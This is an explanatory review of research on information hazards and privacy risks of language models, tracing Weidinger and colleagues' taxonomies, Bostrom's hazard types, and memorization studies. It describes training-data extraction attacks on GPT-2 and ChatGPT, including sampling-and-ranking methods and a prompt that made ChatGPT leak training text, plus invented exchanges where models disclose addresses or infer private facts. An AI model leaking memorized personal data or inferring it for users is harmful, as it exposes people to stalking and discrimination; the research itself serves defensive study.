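# Laura Weidinger on information hazards and privacy risks of language models

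## The concept of information hazards and early evidence that language models memorize text

Laura Weidinger moved from cognitive science to studying how to evaluate the safety of AI systems. The biography for her 2024 talk *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of AI systems* lists her as a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. In December 2021, she and 22 co-authors from DeepMind published a long survey of the harms that language models might cause. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts 21 risks into six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and automation, access and environmental harms. It marks a risk as "observed" if people had already documented it and "anticipated" if it still needed evidence. Information hazards are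 harms from true information that a model gives out. The paper's discussion of them draws on a philosopher's catalogue of the ways true information can cause harm, and on security experiments that recovered training text from language models.

### How a language model learns to predict text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a passage, it produces a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole passage:

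Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

At the start of training, the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, produce poor predictions. The training software goes through a huge collection of documents, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. To generate text, the software picks the next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

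In *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2020) gives a simple example of memorization. After "Mary had a little", a trained model will give "lamb" a high probability. But if one training document happened to repeat "Mary had a little wombat" many times, the model might predict "wombat" instead. It would have memorized the phrase, meaning that it gives this specific piece of training text a higher probability than general knowledge of English would explain.

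The training objective does not prevent memorization. A model that had stored the continuation of every passage in its training data would get a perfect score. Engineers therefore compare the model's average error on training text with its average error on text it has never processed, and call a large gap overfitting. Large language models show almost no gap. This is weak evidence that they hold no individual documents, though many people took it that way, because a model can have much lower error on a few memorized passages without much changing the average.

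### Bostrom's information hazards

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He excludes false information because the ways it hurts people are mostly obvious.

He also declines to estimate how common or serious these harms are or to weigh them against the benefits of information, which he says anyone drawing policy conclusions would have to do first. So calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to withhold it. For example, information about a fugitive's location is hazardous to him if someone might give it to the police, but giving it to them may be good.

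Bostrom sorts hazards both by the form in which information travels and by the kind of harm that results. These are the types that bear on language models:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that people could already find. If public debate concentrates on defending against viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viral weapons deserve a closer look.
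- An enemy hazard arises when information strengthens someone who might do harm. A burglar does better if he knows where a household keeps its money and when the owners will be back.
- An intellectual property hazard is a firm's risk of losing ground because another firm obtains its intellectual property, for example by reverse-engineering its products.
- A disappointment hazard is the risk that bad news will hurt the person who receives it. Bostrom imagines a mother on her deathbed whose only son has died in a faraway war. If the letter is late, she dies in peace.
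- An embarrassment hazard is the risk of distress or lost reputation when embarrassing facts come out. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, in which a new policy of publishing detailed transcripts seemed to stifle dissent.
- An information infrastructure misuse hazard arises when a system works exactly as its builders intended and does harm by working. A government database on citizens might never malfunction, and a later government could still use it against people it considers disloyal.

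Bostrom calls it a mistake to assume that discussing a public idea further can do no more harm. This attention hazard matters a good deal for models trained on web pages, because the usual defense of them is that everything in them was already public. He also allows that privacy might matter in itself, so that a person's life could be worse because other people know something about them, even if nobody acts on it.

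### Planted secrets and the exposure measure

Bostrom's catalogue leaves open whether a language model would ever disclose a particular person's data. In *The Secret Sharer*, released in 2018 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2019, Carlini, Liu and colleagues gave engineers a way to measure that risk.

"The Secret Sharer" (Carlini et al., 2019) begins with a small demonstration. The researchers added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a model of about 600,000 parameters on the result. The model was much smaller than the data, so it couldn't store a copy of everything. But when the researchers typed the sentence up to the first few digits of the number, the model completed the rest.

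A demonstration like this doesn't say how strongly a model has memorized something, and the raw probability of the text is a poor guide. Any decent model of English will rate "Mary had a little lamb" above "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. The fair comparison is between a planted secret and other secrets of the same form that could have been planted but weren't. So the researchers picked a random value, such as the nine digits in "The random number is 281265017", and inserted the sentence into the training data. They called it a canary, after the bird in the coal mine. After training, they ranked it by probability among all the possible values, with rank 1 for the most probable. The exposure of the canary is then

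exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

where |R| is the number of possible values. Suppose there are 1,024 of them. A canary at rank 1 has exposure 10 − 0 = 10, the maximum. At rank 512 its exposure is 10 − 9 = 1, which is the median across all possible values and so about what one would expect with no memorization at all. Each extra point halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model needs in order to hit the secret. For a nine-digit number the maximum is about 30. When Carlini and colleagues planted one such number a single time in the financial news, the trained model ranked it first out of a billion.

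Overfitting could not explain this. In one run, the canary's exposure reached 3 after one pass through the data and 8 after three. An exposure of 3 meant the canary was eight times as likely as a random alternative. In another run, with so little data that the model was bound to overfit eventually, exposure rose until the tenth pass, when the model did best on unseen text, and stopped rising when overfitting began. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as weight decay (a penalty on complex models) and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), left the canary extractable. Differentially private training, which puts a mathematical limit on the influence of any one example, removed the effect but made the model somewhat less accurate.

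Planted numbers are artificial, so the team also trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, which contained real credit card and social security numbers. They extracted three of the ten secrets they tested. Results for Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in email, were more reassuring. With a training set of a billion sequences, very rare canaries showed negligible exposure, and even one inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low to extract. Exposure evidently depends heavily on how often a secret appears relative to the rest of the data.

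This left room for doubt about the largest models. The Enron models were small, and each trained on a few megabytes of text. The models companies were building by 2020 made only a few passes over very large collections of text. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) quotes two submissions to the US Patent Office that relied on this difference. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expected any copying of a given work to be "at most, de minimis", and OpenAI wrote that well-constructed systems generally do not regenerate any nontrivial portion of their training data unaltered.

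### Extracting text from GPT-2

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tested that expectation on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. Its error on training text was only about 10% lower than on unseen text. The model and the web pages were both public, which limited the harm an attack could do. But OpenAI had never released the assembled dataset, so the researchers had to carry out the attack without consulting it.

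They needed a definition that would separate a troubling case from a harmless one, since a model has to memorize the spelling of ordinary words. They call a string extractable if some prompt exists for which the model gives that string as its most likely continuation. A string s is then k-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and appears in at most k of the training examples X:

|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

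The name alludes to eidetic, or photographic, memory. A software license that appears on thousands of pages has a large k, and a model's ability to recite it should not be a concern. A phone number that appears on one page has k = 1. Under this definition, a model that obeys the prompt "repeat the following sentence" would count as having memorized any sentence it was given. The researchers dealt with this by using short prompts.

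The attack had two stages. First the team had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples of about 200 words each: a third from an empty prompt, a third with extra randomness at the start, and a third from a few words of web text. Then they looked for samples to which GPT-2 assigned an unusually high probability compared with a second measure, such as one from a smaller model or an ordinary file compressor. This comparison filters out text that is probable for reasons other than memorization, such as a phrase repeated over and over. The researchers combined the three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, picked 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations, searched for them on the web, and had OpenAI check them against the training data.

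Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 contained text verbatim from the training set. The best configuration, which combined web prompts with the file compressor, had a rate of 67%. Ranking by GPT-2's probability alone worked far worse, with a rate of 9% for samples generated from an empty prompt. Much of the recovered text was mundane, such as news headlines, error logs and licenses. But 46 samples named individuals outside the news, and 32 held contact details, half of them for private persons. One sample gave a man's name, work address, email, phone and fax number, which Wallace and colleagues traced to only six web pages.

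None of this was strictly secret, but the researchers appeal to contextual integrity, the view that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. The man had put his details online as the contact for a software project, so a customer service chatbot that recited them would be using them for a different purpose. GPT-2 also combined memorized fragments. One sample described a real murder but named a man who had been the victim of an unrelated crime as the killer. The false accusation plainly harms someone, but it falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information.

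The paper lists nine memorized random character sequences that each came from a single training document, but every one occurred there at least 10 times, and one occurred 311 times. Carlini says that memorized personal data from a single document was usually repeated there too. GPT-2 had also made about 12 passes over its training data. The study is therefore good evidence that a secret can leak when it is in only a single document, but much weaker evidence that it can leak after appearing only once.

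The researchers also used repetition to study model size. One training document contained many Reddit links, each repeated a different number of times, and OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in several sizes on the same data. The largest version reproduced every link in the test that occurred 33 times or more. The medium version, with 345 million parameters, reproduced half of these, and the smallest reproduced none. Even when the prompt included more of the link, the smallest version reproduced only the one that occurred 359 times. Carlini and colleagues put the gap between the largest and smallest versions at more than 18-fold in one setting, but Carlini put it at tenfold in a summary for Google, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Carlini and colleagues expected leakage to get worse as models grew.

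### Where "at least 0.1%" comes from

In their 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues cite the GPT-2 study for the estimate that at least 0.1% of samples consisted of text copied verbatim from the training data. This wording is slightly too strong, since the original claim is that these samples *contain* memorized text, which may be only part of a sample. The figure comes from the study's closing discussion and is a share of the model's output, calculated as 604 divided by 600,000. A later paper, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, restates the result as at least 0.00000015% of the training dataset.

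The figure is a lower bound because the researchers read only 1,800 of the 600,000 samples, and the calculation assumes the other 598,200 contained nothing memorized. The researchers call it an "extremely loose lower bound". The true share is unknown, and scaling up the hit rate among the candidates, about one in three, wouldn't give a reliable estimate because the researchers chose those candidates for looking suspicious.

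Short prompts can also fail to reveal memorized text. When GPT-2 always chose the most likely next token, it continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, and "pi is 3.14159" with 799. However, the researchers came across at least one memorized passage without mounting an attack, among the 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to demonstrate GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor.

Wallace and colleagues found that about 13% of the memorized samples contained names or contact information, some of it belonging to companies. The rate relevant to privacy is therefore roughly one generated sample in 7,700, which is a lower bound for the same reason.

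## What the 2021 report says about information hazards, and how the 2022 paper changed it

Weidinger and colleagues group three risks under information hazards. The GPT-2 study is evidence for only one of them, that a model will leak private information. The other two, which were mostly forecasts in 2021, are that a model will correctly infer private facts about someone, and that it will leak or infer sensitive information such as a military secret.

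In all three cases the information is in the model's training data or can be inferred from it. "Private" information concerns an individual, while "sensitive" information also includes secrets and knowledge that could help someone do harm. Weidinger and colleagues stress that these risks don't require bad intentions or misuse, so a chatbot built in good faith and used properly can still give an answer that violates somebody's rights. They illustrate each risk with an invented exchange between a user and a model.

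### Leaks and inferences

In the exchange about leaks, a user asks for the address and phone number of Alice Talbot, a fictitious Facebook employee, and the model replies with a street address in San Jose. Weidinger and colleagues label this risk "observed", citing the GPT-2 study and Lee Luda, a chatbot that disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data.

A model can leak details that a person never put online, because someone else posted them or an earlier data breach exposed them. It can also leak the details of someone who agreed to the use of their data and later withdrew consent. Weidinger and colleagues compare the effect to doxing, the publication of someone's personal details, often to humiliate or threaten them. They acknowledge that search engines already make such details easy to find, so the harm a model adds must depend on how hard the information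 was to find before.

They also cite a result that suggests how much a model's performance can depend on stored answers, though it is unrelated to privacy. Lewis and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter version of the T5 model on question answering. Its score for exactly correct answers fell from 44.7 to 22.0 when they removed every test question whose answer the model could have copied from its training set.

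In the exchange about inference, a user who intends to bribe, blackmail, stalk or harass an unnamed politician asks about the politician's personal life. Based on the politician's stated preferences and social media posts, the model answers that the politician spends most of their time in Marseille, often consults escort services and has two children whom they refuse to recognize publicly. This risk is labeled "anticipated".

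An inference like this relies on patterns in data about other people. If most people who follow certain accounts share a political view, a model that has learned this pattern can make a good guess about a newcomer who follows the same accounts, even if she has never mentioned politics. Weidinger and colleagues cite research that predicts political orientation, age and even addiction relapses from tweets, and they expect a user's prompts to be about as revealing. That research used other language tools, so they call the risk "anticipated" for large language models. They describe the loss of privacy as collective because it comes from what other people have disclosed, which means that keeping quiet about one's own life offers only partial protection.

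Under this claim, the model still needs some information from which to infer the private fact, but it doesn't need the fact itself or any private data about the person. In the Marseille exchange, it has the politician's own posts.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that a leak and an inference "differ entirely in their root cause", though they may feel like the same violation to the victim. In a leak, the model acts as a "storage device" for its training data. This risk exists whatever task the model performs, and the remedy may be technical, such as differential privacy. An inference may be tied to a particular application, and they suggest preventing the model from making certain types of inference.

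If engineers delete Alice Talbot's address from every training document, the model can no longer recite it from memory. But even if they delete every document about the politician, a user can still paste the politician's posts into the prompt and ask what they imply. Differential privacy wouldn't prevent this either, since the inference depends on patterns that many training examples share.

In practice, it can be hard to tell from outside whether a model inferred something or memorized it. The Marseille answer might come from reasoning about the posts or from a gossip column that the model had memorized. Either could produce a true answer, so someone who wants to fix the problem would need to find out which one did.

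### Secrets and dangerous knowledge

In the invented example for sensitive information, a user asks about NASA's biggest ongoing security vulnerability, and the model discloses classified information it has inferred from many documents. Weidinger and colleagues label this risk "anticipated" too. They imagine that future models will be able to piece together a military strategy or a business secret from scattered sources.

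The only evidence they list comes from Wallace and colleagues, who found that GPT-2's training data included GitHub threads, where programmers discuss code. Such a thread might describe an unfixed security flaw, and a model could reveal it to someone who would never have found the thread. The finding is evidence that GPT-2 was trained on the kind of text that could lead to such a disclosure, but not that it made one.

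The other examples are a mixed group:

- A user asks for a reliable method of suicide and the model answers truthfully. Weidinger and colleagues call such an answer correct but poor, since it misses the opportunity to recommend a helpline.
- A model works out that a user has a severe illness and tells them, with no professional there to support them. For comparison, Weidinger and colleagues describe neonatal intensive care, where information systems may give frail elderly relatives less bad news, or only good news, until they have support.
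- A user asks which members of parliament would be most likely to accept a bribe, and the model infers the answer from voting records.

The information in the suicide example may be easy to find elsewhere, and the harm comes partly from what the answer leaves out. In the bribery example, every input is public, and the danger comes from combining them. A single technical remedy seems unlikely to cover both.

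Weidinger and colleagues seem to have recognized this, writing that disclosure can also protect people from harm and that the ethics of secrecy is controversial in national security, trade and science. They doubt that there are simple ways to reduce information hazards without introducing new forms of censorship or making useful information inaccessible. Researchers can decide case by case whether to publish a dangerous result, but such control may be impossible once the information is inside a model. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires. The memoir *Spycatcher*, which he calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

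### Where a risk starts and where to fix it

Private details should not be in the training data, so that is the natural place to deal with a leak. A leak also depends on how readily the model reproduces what it has stored and on who has access to the model, so developers can redact the data, train with differential privacy and restrict access at the same time. For this reason, Weidinger and colleagues treat a risk's origin as only a partial guide to how to mitigate it. They add that a fix further downstream is sometimes more tractable than one at the source.

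This is compatible with their insistence, in the passage on leaks and inferences, that successful mitigation begins with identifying the source, if knowing the source mainly helps to rule out remedies that can't work. A developer who knows that an answer was an inference knows not to rely on redaction, but still has to decide whether to retrain the model, filter its answers or drop the product.

They trace information hazards to the choice of training data and to models that are not robust against leaking, but neither explains how a model infers private information. They come closest when they remark that some intentional uses, such as certain surveillance tools, may do harm when they are highly accurate, which calls the whole application into question. This seems the right way to think about software that infers sexual orientation or religion, because better engineering would make the problem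 worse.

### How well Bostrom's concept fits

Weidinger and colleagues quote Bostrom's general definition but don't use his narrower types, so matching their examples to those types requires interpretation. Some examples are easy to match, such as a leaked trade secret, which is an intellectual property hazard. Bostrom treats this type as a special case of the harm that competitors do each other, often unintentionally, which fits the point that information hazards don't require anyone to intend harm.

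Alice Talbot's address creates an enemy hazard if a stalker obtains it. If nobody acts on it, the only harm is to privacy itself, which Bostrom suggests people may value for its own sake. The NASA vulnerability is also an enemy hazard, but "attention hazard" fits better if the flaw was already in an old public thread. Bostrom's adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, and a model that picks out one flaw from millions of pages has done much of that search.

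The diagnosis is harder to classify, but it is closer to what Bostrom calls an evocation hazard, in which a particular way of presenting something triggers a reaction that a different presentation would not. Weidinger and colleagues are worried about a patient who hears the news in the wrong way, without support. The case also resembles a disappointment hazard, but Bostrom notes that when someone is bound to hear bad news eventually, the disappointment is already "committed".

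A more serious problem is that Weidinger and colleagues follow Bostrom in limiting their category to true information, yet include harms caused by false information. When they discuss governments and employers that rely on inferred traits, they count as victims both the people the system classifies correctly and those it misclassifies, who are equally exposed to unfair discrimination. A man who loses a job because software wrongly labels him gay is harmed by a false label, not by the exposure of a private fact.

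Including people who are falsely labelled makes sense, because the same system harms them and the people it labels correctly, often in the same way, and an auditor may be unable to check which labels are true. But their case has no obvious place in the taxonomy. The misinformation area deals mostly with people who believe a false claim and act on it, and much less with the people the claim is about. GPT-2's false murder accusation is hard to place for the same reason.

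### The border with malicious uses

Weidinger and colleagues put malicious uses in a separate area of the taxonomy, which they define by the user's intention to cause harm, whereas they define information hazards by the content of the output. Several of their examples meet both definitions. The user who asks about the politician is planning blackmail or worse, and the discussion of sensitive information has a passage on malicious users. The area for malicious uses includes surveillance. In one example, a user has a model flag any text that criticizes the government, and a model that does this to someone's messages is inferring their political views.

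One could sort the cases by whether the harm requires a malicious user. An address can leak to someone who is only curious, so leaks belong with information hazards. Bribing a member of parliament requires a user who wants to bribe them, so that example would no longer belong there. Weidinger and colleagues come close to this test when they note that some risks occur only if a user deliberately pursues a particular task, but they don't apply it consistently.

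The report also discusses privacy under human-computer interaction. In its invented example, a user asks what to cook for dinner and the chatbot asks how they are feeling. The worry is that people will confide in a chatbot that seems human. Its account of privacy is therefore spread over three of the report's six areas and covers leaks, inferences, surveillance and users' confidences.

### What the 2022 paper changed

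Six months after the report, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) condensed it into 16 pages for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The 23 authors are the same, in a different order. They discuss evidence and mitigations for the observed risks, and describe the anticipated ones in less detail. The abstract still gives the total as 21 risks, although the paper now has headings for 20.

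| Topic | 2021 report | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Risks under information hazards | Three | Two: leaks (observed) and inferences (anticipated) |
| Secrets | Part of a separate, anticipated risk | Part of the risk of leaks |
| Main evidence for leaks | GPT-2 and Lee Luda | GPT-2 and Copilot |
| Redaction of training data | Recommended | Not mentioned for this area |
| Mitigation for inferences | Prevent certain types of inference | Nothing specific |
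| False inferences | Misclassified people suffer discrimination | Harm can follow if people believe the inference |
| Secrecy, transparency and censorship | A short discussion | Absent |
| Invented exchanges | One for each risk | None |

The Copilot case gave Weidinger and her coauthors a reason to merge the categories. Copilot, a coding assistant based on GPT-3, had leaked working API keys, which are strings of characters that act as passwords between programs. An API key is secret, but it isn't a fact about anyone's private life. In 2021 the authors had only anticipated that secrets would leak, but now they could document it.

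The merger also blurred the distinction between leaks and inferences. The 2022 paper's evidence for leaks includes the prediction that models may one day piece together a military strategy or business secret, although this would be an inference and nobody had observed it. The paper also omits the "storage device" passage, the discussion of points of origin, and most of the examples of dangerous or distressing knowledge, including the questions about suicide and bribery.

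Weidinger and colleagues make a stronger claim about inference in the 2022 paper than in the 2021 report. They first wrote that a privacy violation could occur without the individual's *private* data in the training set, and later that it can occur without any of the individual's data there. They add that a model could help someone build detailed profiles of people without their knowledge or consent.

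The treatment of false inferences is also clearer in the 2022 paper. If a model wrongly infers someone's sexual orientation, and others hear of it or act on it, the person can suffer discrimination just as if it were true. This explains the harm to misclassified people better than the 2021 report did, because it identifies other people's belief as the cause. It also moves the category further from Bostrom's concept, since the text now covers errors, although the heading still refers to "correctly inferring".

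For information hazards as a whole, the 2022 paper lists algorithmic tools, such as differential privacy, and responsible release strategies as mitigations. Only the release strategies could do much about inferences. The paper probably offers nothing more specific because it includes a section on mitigation only for observed risks. It also omits redaction without arguing against it, which is odder because the abstract of the 2021 report presents redaction as the way to deal with leaks at their origin.

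Dropping the passage on secrecy and censorship was a more serious loss. Without its warning that suppressing information can itself cause harm, a reader of the shorter 2022 paper could easily conclude that a model should disclose as few sensitive facts as possible.

### Later uses of the category

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, moved from listing risks to measuring them, and extended the work to models that produce images, audio and video. They propose evaluating systems at three layers. The capability layer covers what a system can output and what its training data contains, including private information. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on society.

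Their example is misinformation, but the scheme suits inferences about people at least as well. A capability test can measure how often a model correctly guesses someone's religion. Whether a recruiter believes the guess is a question about human interaction, and whether employers as a group begin to screen applicants this way is a question about systemic impact. A test that counted only correct guesses would miss the harm from false but credible inferences.

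In *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) included the category in a set of instructions that a responsible model should not follow, and assessed how six popular models responded. According to *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024), 248 of the 939 prompts fall under "Information Hazards", slightly more than the 243 under "Malicious Uses". Its description refers to private or safety-critical information, a phrase that Weidinger and colleagues used in 2021 and dropped in 2022.

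The dataset sorts responses into six types, which range from refusing to help to following the instruction, with disclaimers and claims of not knowing in between. This measures whether a model will answer, which is only part of the original concern. A model that invents an address for Alice Talbot and a model that gives her real one have both followed the instruction, but only the second has leaked anything. A refusal is also weak evidence that the information isn't stored in the model, since a different prompt may elicit it.

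The most extensive reuse is in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database of risks from published frameworks. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues adapted their list of domains from an existing taxonomy. An entry they quote from it, "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information", matches a heading in the 2022 paper word for word.

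The repository still puts leaks and correct inferences in a single subdomain, which also covers the loss of confidential intellectual property, but it no longer calls them "information hazards". The subdomain is part of "Privacy & security", alongside attacks on AI systems. Help with building weapons comes under malicious actors, and harmful advice comes under toxic content. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to two very different risks, a model leaking its training data and government surveillance, and they put surveillance under malicious actors too. This arrangement is easier to apply than the one from 2021, but it no longer groups together harms that come from true information, as Bostrom's concept did.

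## Leaks of training data since 2021, and how the proposed mitigations have worked

Lee Luda, also spelled Iruda, was the 2021 report's only example of a leak from a chatbot in public use. Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, built the chatbot from private KakaoTalk messages that it had obtained through two of its own apps. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that the messages contained some 9.4 billion sentences from about 600,000 users, and that Scatter Lab trained its model without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them.

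In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found eight violations of privacy law by Scatter Lab and ordered it to pay 103.3 million won. The privacy policies of the two apps had mentioned "new service development", but the commission decided that logging in did not amount to consent to this use. Users also sued, and on June 12, 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently pseudonymized the data and that the training was exempt as scientific research (Hogan Lovells, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court’s Civil Division)*). Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, reports that the damages were 100,000 to 400,000 won (about $73 to $290) per affected user and that Scatter Lab appealed.

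The Lee Luda case is weaker evidence about language models than the 2021 report suggests. According to Jo, the chatbot selected its replies from a database of about 100 million real sentences by women in their twenties. A chatbot like this can disclose an address by retrieving a sentence that contains it, even if its model has memorized nothing. Differentially private training would probably not have prevented such disclosures, but deleting addresses from the database would have.

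### How much text models memorize

Better evidence came from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), in which Carlini and colleagues gave models the opening of a passage from their training data and checked whether they continued it word for word. The models did so more often when they were larger, when the training data contained more copies of the passage, and when the opening was longer. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues call this discoverable memorization and estimate that many models have memorized roughly 1% of their training data by this measure, using openings of about 50 tokens.

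An outsider usually can't prompt a model with its own training data, so this figure is weak evidence of what an attacker could get. The GPT-2 attack, which didn't need the training data, had confirmed only about 600 memorized samples. Either such attacks were weak, or they worked well but the researchers couldn't check most of the output by hand.

Nasr and colleagues found that the difficulty was mostly in checking whether a model's output came from its training data. They ran the same kind of attack on nine open models whose training data is public, so software could check all of the output against it. From a billion tokens of output per model, they recovered between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token strings of training text. Memorized text made up between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output, and larger models generally produced more of it. The 2021 report's estimate of "at least 0.1%",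 taken from the GPT-2 study, looks reasonable beside these rates, although it is a share of samples rather than tokens.

They then tested the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. At first it seemed to leak almost nothing, probably because it had been further trained to act as a helpful assistant. But the researchers found a way to make it stop responding like a chatbot, after which it produced training text 150 times as often. They recovered more than 10,000 examples for $200 in fees. They told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack didn't work on any other commercial model they tried. The assistant training had evidently made ChatGPT's memorized text harder to extract without removing it. A developer who tests only a model's ordinary behavior could therefore badly underestimate how much it can leak.

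### Telling memorization from a good guess

A model can also reproduce a passage that was not in its training data, because some text is easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a count of reproduced training passages means little without a comparison count for similar passages outside the training data.

They made this comparison with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which were in the training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which were too recent to be included. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the real one exactly.

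| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate, from unseen passages | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | About 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | About 5% |

The 24% is the ratio of two rates: OLMo 2 reproduced fewer than one in 50 of the unseen 10-token continuations, which was still about a quarter of its rate for continuations from the training data. A researcher who tested only training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization. The problem almost disappears at 50 tokens, where the 0.04% comes from a single match with a supposedly unseen passage that turned out to be in the training data.

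Older counts based on short matches, with no comparison, are therefore probably too high. Subtracting a quarter would not correct them, since that ratio applies to one model and one kind of text. The problem affects the results of Nasr and colleagues much less. They required 50 matching tokens because they had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 between their data and newer news articles.

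Personal data complicates this, because a phone number is short but hard to guess. A short match can be strong evidence of memorization if the matching text was unpredictable, so the exposure measure from "The Secret Sharer" is a better test here.

Cooper and colleagues also found a great deal of memorized text that nobody could extract in practice. They compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a newer book by the same author that was not. For passages covering 68.5% of the older novel, the model gave the true continuation a higher probability than it gave any comparable passage of the newer book. But many of these probabilities were minuscule. A continuation with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Within a more realistic 100,000 attempts, only 12.3% of the novel was extractable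 word for word.

### Redaction, deduplication and output filters

In 2021, Weidinger and her co-authors listed redaction as a known defense against leaks, but warned that it might be impractical for text scraped from the web. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, tested it on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned (further trained) versions of GPT-2 on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. For redaction, they used a tagger, a program that recognizes names and similar details, and replaced whatever it found with a blank.

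Lukas and colleagues found that an attacker could extract 23% of the personal names in the court cases from the largest model they tested this way, and 0% after redaction. They nevertheless conclude that redaction reduces leaks without preventing them, because taggers miss some personal data. On clinical records, one modern tagger caught 97% of names and 80% of the numbers that identify care units. Catching 97% of names would still leave 30,000 in a dataset that mentions a million. The court-case experiment would probably not have detected leaks of missed names, since Lukas and colleagues also used taggers to identify the personal data whose leakage they measured.

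Some details also identify people only in combination. Lukas and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63% and 87% of the US population. A tagger that looks for names will leave all three in the text. Scatter Lab, for example, removed the surnames from 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences it posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the sentences still contained 22 given names, 34 locations, and details of gender and relationships. The commission ruled that this information could identify specific individuals.

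Redaction also makes a model worse at predicting new text. Lukas and colleagues measured this by perplexity, where lower is better. The undefended model had a perplexity of 9, and the model trained on redacted text had 16. Much of the difference comes from the loss of the names themselves, because the undefended model scored 14 when the researchers hid the personal data in its output.

Repetition makes leaks more likely. In experiments by Lukas and colleagues, a piece of personal data that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, therefore seems promising, but it did not reduce leaks when Nasr and colleagues compared Pythia models trained with and without it, at two sizes. For the larger size, memorized text made up 0.60% of the output with deduplication and 0.55% without it. This may be because removing duplicate documents leaves passages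 that many different documents quote. The test covered all kinds of text, so deduplication might still help with personal data.

An output filter compares a model's answer with the training data and blocks matches. A filter that looks only for exact copies misses near-copies. When Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token changes in each 50-token passage of *The Da Vinci Code*, the extractable share rose from 12.3% to 18.7%. A filter also leaves the memorized text in the model, so it offers no protection once a developer publishes the model's parameters and others can run it without the filter.

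### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the result of training. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single example. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

Pr(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Let O be the set of trained models that would output Alice Talbot's address. Suppose training without the one example that contains her address has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a model. If ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so including the example can raise the chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. If ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the limit is roughly 0.3%.

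Engineers achieve this by changing how the model learns from each batch of examples. Every example has a gradient, a list of numbers that specifies how to adjust the parameters to make that example more probable. The training software first clips each gradient gᵢ to a maximum length C:

clipped gᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 is unchanged. The software then sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and uses the result to update the model. Clipping limits what a single example can contribute, and the noise hides most of what remains. Patterns shared by thousands of examples still stand out from the noise because their contributions add up.

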